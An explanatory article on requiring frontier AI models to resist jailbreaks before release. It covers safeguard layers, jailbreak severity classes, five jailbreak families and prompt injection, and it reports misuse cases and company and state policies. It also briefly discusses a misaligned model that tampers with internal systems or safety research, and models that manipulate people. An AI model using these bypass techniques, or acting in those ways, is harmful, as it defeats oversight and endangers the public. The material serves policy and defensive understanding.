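# Preventing jailbreaks of advanced AI systems as a condition of release

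## What a jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system so that it gives help its developer meant it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where jailbreaking means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The most capable AI models can now help with cyberattacks and risky biological research. Some developers hold such a model back until they think its safeguards (measures against misuse, inside the model or around it) can withstand attempts to get past them. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers. It said that a general release of a model that capable would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards around it, followed in June.

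### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

Models like these are frontier models, the most capable of their time. Another from 2026 is GPT-6 Astra, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. That text includes malicious code and instructions for crimes. Developers filter it, but the model still picks up dangerous knowledge.

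A second stage of training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method OpenAI pioneered, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate as helpful and harmless. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against a written set of principles. The model learns to refuse requests during this stage. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) explains that this training suppresses dangerous knowledge but does not remove it, and that a jailbreak works by reaching the knowledge that remains.

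Removing certain harmful sources before training may keep a model from learning harmful skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, saw early evidence of this, but wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that nobody yet knew how targeted or effective the technique would be. Some abilities also have no single source to remove. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

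### The path of a request

A programmer might ask a deployed model to look for security holes in a large piece of software. The request is dual use, meaning the same work can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Both a defender trying to close the holes and an attacker trying to exploit them would want the results. Anthropic cites this case as a reason for not blocking all cybersecurity work on Fable 5.

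The provider can decide how much access an account gets before checking the wording of a request. OpenAI may block an individual user's identifier after suspicious biology or chemistry requests, and may cut off an organisation that breaks the rules repeatedly. A provider can also vary the safeguards by account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra users whose accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. Vetted users can get a version with some safeguards removed, an arrangement developers call trusted access.

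If the account is in good standing, the request goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that labels it as allowed or not. On many systems, a blocked request ends in a refusal. When Fable 5 launched, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests instead, and users were notified when this happened.

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block or flag some harmless ones, which are called false positives. Even low rates add up. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier set of classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 of every million requests. It says that this refusal rate and a 23% increase in computing cost made the system less practical to deploy. Anthropic nonetheless chose to block more harmless requests with Fable 5, at least at first. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*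 (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months after launch, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

A request that passes the input classifier reaches the model, which may still refuse because of its training. If the model answers, an output classifier checks the answer. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe three arrangements: the classifier can check the finished answer before the user sees it, check the text as it appears and cut it off midway, or have the model try again. Separate input and output checks can miss attacks in which the user and the model agree on innocent words as code for dangerous ones, because the answer looks harmless by itself. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question.

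The last check comes after the user has the answer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests. People can't read that many logs, so software has to sort them first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, in which the model itself assesses, right after each response, whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm was at stake and how urgently a person should look at it. The developer can use this kind of review to close an attacker's account and to find techniques that the other checks missed, although the attacker already has the first bad answer by then.

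The order given here is a simplification. Companies keep the details of their systems private, so outsiders have had to infer some of what they know. For example, Deng and colleagues (2024, as summarised by Dhahbi and Thimmaraju) timed the responses of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat and concluded that these services were checking their answers while still generating them.

Developers use several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them, an approach they call defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The combination helps less when the safeguards miss the same requests. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated,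 one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same disguise works against all three, the figure stays close to one in ten.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

People use "jailbreak" for anything from a rude joke to a working method for extracting weapons advice, and arguments about whether a model "has been jailbroken" often depend on which of these they mean. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then offered one way of classifying jailbreaks.

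The diagram in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) arranges requests from benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Anthropic sets the classifier's boundary before the point where danger begins, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band the safety margin. Similarly, British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove that they are at least 18. A 22-year-old who buys wine without showing ID has got past the shop's rule but is old enough to buy it. In the same way, a jailbreak that only gets requests in the safety margin past the classifier probably does no harm.

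A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies in the safety margin or sometimes in the ambiguous zone next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour that the developer actually wanted to prevent. Anthropic rates most of these as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker who can do only one thing still lacks most of what an attack requires. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours with a single technique.

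How much a technique unlocks is separate from how dangerous the unlocked material is. The danger depends largely on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available sources give. For example, a friend who reads out the recipe on the flour packet gives someone learning to bake no uplift, but a friend who can look at the dough and explain why it hasn't risen gives a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute measured uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery, the production of live virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study measured written plans, and carrying one out also takes laboratory skill.

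Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as minor by the same standard. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, but several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and the government had at first taken the report seriously enough to restrict the model.

Testers define "universal" differently, so a jailbreak could count as universal for one and fall short for another. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), described a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model over the many exchanges a harmful project would take. The institute's written definition is an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Anthropic has also used a stricter category,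 the "highly effective" universal jailbreak, which must extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions within a domain. A jailbreak can also be universal in biology but useless for cyberattacks, because different classifiers may guard the two.

### Families of jailbreak

Researchers have catalogued many jailbreak techniques, and new ones keep appearing. Most fall into five families, grouped by what they exploit.

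- Disguise of purpose: the attacker presents a harmful request as research, fiction or authorised security work, or has the model play a character who would agree to it.
- Unusual encoding: the attacker writes the request in altered spelling, a cipher or an uncommon language, so that a filter misses what the model can still make out.
- Long or gradual conversation: the attacker begins with harmless questions and moves by small steps, so that no message looks much worse than the one before it.
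- Splitting a task: the attacker breaks a harmful project into pieces that look ordinary on their own and asks for each one separately.
- Automated search: the attacker has a program produce and test prompts in large numbers, keeping whatever gets furthest.

These families target different parts of the system. Encoding works best against a guard that is weaker than the model it protects. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack for this reason, if it follows a language or code that the monitoring model does not. Disguise of purpose is hard for every layer to detect, because the words may be exactly those an honest professional would use and the system cannot check the story. Newer models are not reliably better at this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

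When a task is split up, there may be no single request that a classifier should block, so the attack is most likely to be caught when someone reviews the logs. Automated search is easier to notice because it tends to produce many failed attempts. Developers also use it to test their own systems. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could rewind or start again whenever the safeguards stopped it. Attackers can also combine families of jailbreaks, for instance by using a program to search for the most effective disguise.

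### Prompt injection, fine-tuning and theft of weights

Three other kinds of attack can also make a model do what its developer forbade, and news coverage sometimes confuses them with jailbreaking. The defences differ, so a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An assistant that reads a web page with hidden instructions might then send its user's files to a stranger. Eric Rescorla makes a similar distinction in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026), between attackers who construct inputs to steer a system and attackers who use the system directly. An injection may borrow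 wording from jailbreaks, but the user is its victim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports findings on jailbreaks and prompt injections separately.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, whereas a jailbreak leaves them unchanged. Businesses fine-tune models to suit a particular trade or style, and some developers sell this as a service. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute warns that access to fine-tuning may create weaknesses that are difficult to fix.

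Stealing a model's weights bypasses the most safeguards. A thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer cannot close an account, run a classifier or review logs. The thief can then remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot repair the stolen copy. Preventing theft requires ordinary computer security, because resistance to jailbreaks does not help. For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation of its internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

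## Why release is made to depend on resistance to jailbreaks

An attacker gains little by jailbreaking or stealing a model that cannot help with anything dangerous. For several years, developers could therefore test each new model for dangerous abilities, find that it lacked them, and release it with fairly light safeguards. The argument for making release depend on resistance to jailbreaks applies once tests can no longer show that a model lacks these abilities.

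### From inability to safeguards

*Safety Cases* (2024) compares the possible grounds for trusting an AI system to reasons for believing that a diamond is safe from a robber. The robber may be an infant, may be in jail, or may not be someone who steals, or the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety. The robber stands for an AI system that might do harm by itself. In cases of misuse, the robber is a person and the model is a tool, but a developer who can no longer argue that the model is incapable of helping with harm still has to argue that its safeguards prevent it from doing so.

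Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the same move for real releases in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They thought a developer could argue that the models of 2024 were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and could argue for much more dangerous models that effective safeguards were in place. Anthropic made the second kind of argument in May 2025. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it argued that its protections against chemical and biological misuse met a standard it had written beforehand.

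The case for restricting a model can also change gradually, as it has in biology. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The safeguards therefore aimed mostly at keeping novices away from known weapons. Anthropic no longer has such evidence for its 2026 models, so it launched Fable 5 with much broader restrictions, even though it had not shown that the newer models could help someone build a weapon.

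The whole argument has five steps:

1. While a model cannot help much with serious harm, its inability protects the public.
2. Once it can help, the public depends on the safeguards.
3. Safeguards that anyone can bypass protect no one.
4. Release puts the model in front of millions of people at once, and the developer cannot undo much of what they then do with it.
5. The developer should therefore show that the safeguards withstand attack before it releases the model.

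Most of this argument rests on facts that people can check, such as how much a model helps with a cyberattack and how much work it takes to get past a classifier. The third step is true as worded, but few real safeguards are that weak. A jailbreak that takes an expert three weeks to find still keeps most people out, at least until the expert publishes it. A release can be undone in the sense that a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for a time in June 2026, but the company cannot recall stolen data.

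The last step is a judgement about who carries the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues describe the convention in safety cases that a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A person who cared more about the benefits of early release could accept every factual premise and still want proof of danger before agreeing to a delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

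The clearest case so far comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that staff found it could, without human guidance, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's own developers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

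The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

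These abilities had also been growing faster than the institute expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute first estimated that they doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed substantially better than the shorter estimate predicted.

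Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview to defenders. It notes that the decision did not stem from its written safety policy, and no law required it. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless. The GPT-2 case shows that developers can overestimate a model's dangers. Mowshowitz nonetheless thinks Anthropic was right, because it had a list of working exploits, while OpenAI had acted on a general worry.

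The delay gave defenders a head start. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Anthropic spent the same weeks on safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called the new protections "robust enough for a general release".

In support of this, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that an outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic released the model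 anyway because it thought complete prevention was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Outsiders contributed to the testing, but Anthropic chose the standard and decided that Fable 5 had met it.

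### What attackers have done with safeguarded models

The argument assumes that people will try to get past safeguards, and some already have. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken the tool and used it to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six key decisions in each attack. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

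In its September 2026 threat report, the company describes misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some listing people's political opinions. In Yemen, a cell used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, and the cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

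Better resistance to jailbreaks would have prevented only part of this. Some attackers used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The biology classifier did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from known weapons and the researchers were studying new compounds.

Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of distillation, in which a rival developer uses a model's answers to train its own model. This is consistent with the stronger safeguards working, but Fable 5 had been public only since June, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

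By July 2026 someone was also selling jailbroken access as a product. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. On 31 March Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language forum. On 21 June Trim returned with a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models, advertised as able to scan a website and write up its weaknesses in under ten minutes. That speed is the seller's claim, and the article does not show how well the tool worked or who used it. But less than three months passed between the guide and the tool, which shows that other people may be able to buy the result soon after one person finds a jailbreak.

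### Help from other models

Safeguards on one model do little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get eight questions past a set of its classifiers designed to block them. The programmer Simon Willison gave the first question, about protective equipment for handling the nerve agent soman, to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the model answered confidently.

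Some attackers turn to other models when one refuses. Trim's guide recommended several to use when Claude still refused. Anthropic's threat report describes a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military links, in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic's classifier blocked one request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The platform's developers had already arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

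Defenders of the condition answer that uplift is what matters, and that it shrinks as other tools catch up. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, as an example. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

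The objection therefore holds for help that many models can give, but it mostly fails when only the newest models can give that help. Another case in the threat report supports the second point. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals could get answers only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic estimated that the weaker models had mainly given clerical help.

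A safeguard justified in this way is useful only for a limited time. In April 2026, Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread soon, perhaps to developers less interested in deploying them safely. Models whose weights anyone can download may speed this up. The months gained are much more valuable if people use them to repair software, as the Glasswing partners did.

### The cost to defenders and researchers

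Critics worry that blocking hurts honest users more than attackers, because a criminal blocked by a classifier has a reason to keep trying, while a hospital's security engineer will probably give up or use a worse tool. Anthropic accepts much of this premise. It set out to block Fable 5 from developing exploits and from penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), while acknowledging that both are part of security professionals' daily work. At launch it also blocked Fable 5 from answering most biology and chemistry questions.

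Keeping capable models away from the public altogether has the same drawback. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that it should go on releasing models that people could misuse on this scale because defenders need the same abilities. Its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from the attack.

The main reply is trusted access for vetted users. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for security professionals. For the most advanced biology, the company now believes that trusted access is the only safe option, because a classifier cannot infer a person's intent from a technical question. Trusted access works well for a large company or a known laboratory, but an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them may find it harder to get. Developers that rely on vetting must also decide what counts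 as proof of good intent.

### Models that misbehave without a jailbreak

Resistance to jailbreaks protects against people who misuse a model, but not against a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for, which Anthropic assesses separately. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The company rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable.

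The critics are right about this, and the sensible response is to add a second condition. Resistance to jailbreaks is still necessary because people could still misuse the model. The second condition would have to apply before release, because a developer's staff use a model before the public does and the model could do harm inside the company. Anthropic, for example, held a 24-hour review before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely.

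Restrictions may not be enough against this second danger in the long run. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that a developer can show its controls are adequate only while its testers can match the model's best attempts to manipulate people. Once a model is about as good at this as human experts, the developer would need evidence that it reliably behaves as intended, which jailbreak tests cannot establish.

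### False confidence

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the searchers may not have been good enough. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, then ran an automated attacker on the same eight questions. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Different classifiers guard Fable 5 against cyberattacks, but the result makes "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" less reassuring than it was in June.

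The strongest attackers may also have more time and money than any tester. Anthropic has written that one company alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve high robustness against misuse by states. It assessed that the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign was working for a state.

A safeguard that passes every test can also be left switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors. Harder tests of the classifiers would not have revealed this, because finding it required someone to check where they were switched on.

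Safety cases have drawn the same criticism in older industries. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who say that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Buhl and colleagues still favour them, partly because other people can find the mistakes in a written argument. Outsiders have much less to check when a developer says only that its model passed.

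## What company policies and laws require before release

The company that builds a model usually sets the standard it must meet before release. Leading developers publish safety policies that name the abilities they consider dangerous and describe the protections a model with those abilities would need. Some governments have added laws. American laws mostly require large developers to publish a policy and follow it, and let them decide how well their safeguards must resist jailbreaks.

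### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In the early versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of a matching AI Safety Level (ASL). The company first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it did.

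Anthropic loosened the link between threshold and release when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, therefore sets out both what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

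Those recommendations for the industry contain the strictest language about jailbreaks. One applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that already exist. The developer of such a model should make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic itself plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, bug bounties and red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). It also expects to meet the industry standard but does not guarantee that it will.

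The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is wider for new weapons. The threshold is a model that can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably, but its own plan is for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. A developer could carry out that plan in full without meeting the recommendation.

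For models that can automate AI research, the recommended standard covers attackers backed by leading states. Anthropic's plan for such models includes internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined. Its automated attacker may already be close to this in biology, where it outperformed the bug bounties.

The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It therefore largely did not cover the best-known case of a company waiting for better safeguards, the move from Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5.

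Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outside review is required only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the report omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that in April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not judge the results.

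Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months, so a release can fall between two of them. The company must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed before. It must also disclose in the reports any departures from earlier promises. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the report, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of existing chemical and biological weapons for the worse because of the gap in its classifiers' coverage of contractors. Under the policy, Anthropic must report such a lapse, but no outsider can penalise the company for it.

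Readers disagree about how much this reporting is worth. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming things it could have withheld. He adds that this assumes it is not leaving out the worst. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. That seems right, but it also means that the policy now binds Anthropic less, even though it tells outsiders more about what the company thinks.

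### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". For a model that reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so much depends on who applies it. OpenAI's Safeguards Report describes the design of its safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews this report alongside one on the model's capabilities, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

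The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI take competitors' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Ten months later, Anthropic also changed its policy to allow for competitors' actions. Each change is understandable by itself, but if every developer's standard depends on what the others do, one careless release could lower them all.

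In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and that it was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI has since released Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides safety work by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse once outsiders can reach it.

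Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models and sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without added protections. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unofficial summary of the previous major version, describes the procedure. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment if the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company then argues in a safety case that its protections, including monitoring and patching jailbreaks, have reduced the risk enough. Governments and other outsiders may inform the decision, but Google's governance bodies approve the safety case.

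Other developers use much the same structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies and finds that they commonly include capability thresholds, protection of model weights and safeguards on deployment. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If the risk is high, Meta limits the model to a small group until protections reduce the risk, and if it is critical, Meta stops development.

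xAI's Risk Management Framework of 2025 is unusual in giving a figure: the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. An outsider could check a number like this, which is more than can be said for "sufficiently minimized". But it is an average over a set of test questions. A model could pass and still give way every time to someone who has the right prompt, depending on how many of the test questions come with a serious jailbreak.

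### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

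The law makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but does not set how strict they must be. A company could face a penalty for skipping a test that its framework promises, such as having outsiders attack its classifiers before each release, but not if it never made that promise. The law also requires companies to report incidents, but it defines these mainly as actual harm and models that escape or deceive their developers, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone probably would not count.

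The commitments that California can enforce under SB 53 may be narrower than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI are best known for, because both companies address the law in separate documents. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53, and its scaling policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" in its own sense. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and explained that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

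*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of California's law, argues that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Two states have already passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

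Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were switched off for contractors. But if auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, a developer can pass with a weak one.

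### The European code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring resistance to jailbreaks. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act does not specify how, but a code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter calls for signatories to have safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signatories also agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

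This standard of robustness is loose. The company first decides what is robust enough and which risks are acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office can then challenge its decision. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the Act and must show that it complies in some other way.

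A safety framework document proves little on its own. METR (2025) wrote a template for companies, with example wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53. METR warned that the template might not be fully compliant and wrote that it did not believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A developer could publish a very similar document while having made little progress on the safeguards themselves.

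### Federal testing in the United States

No U.S. federal law requires developers to prove that their safeguards work before release. The government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and developers take part by agreement. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

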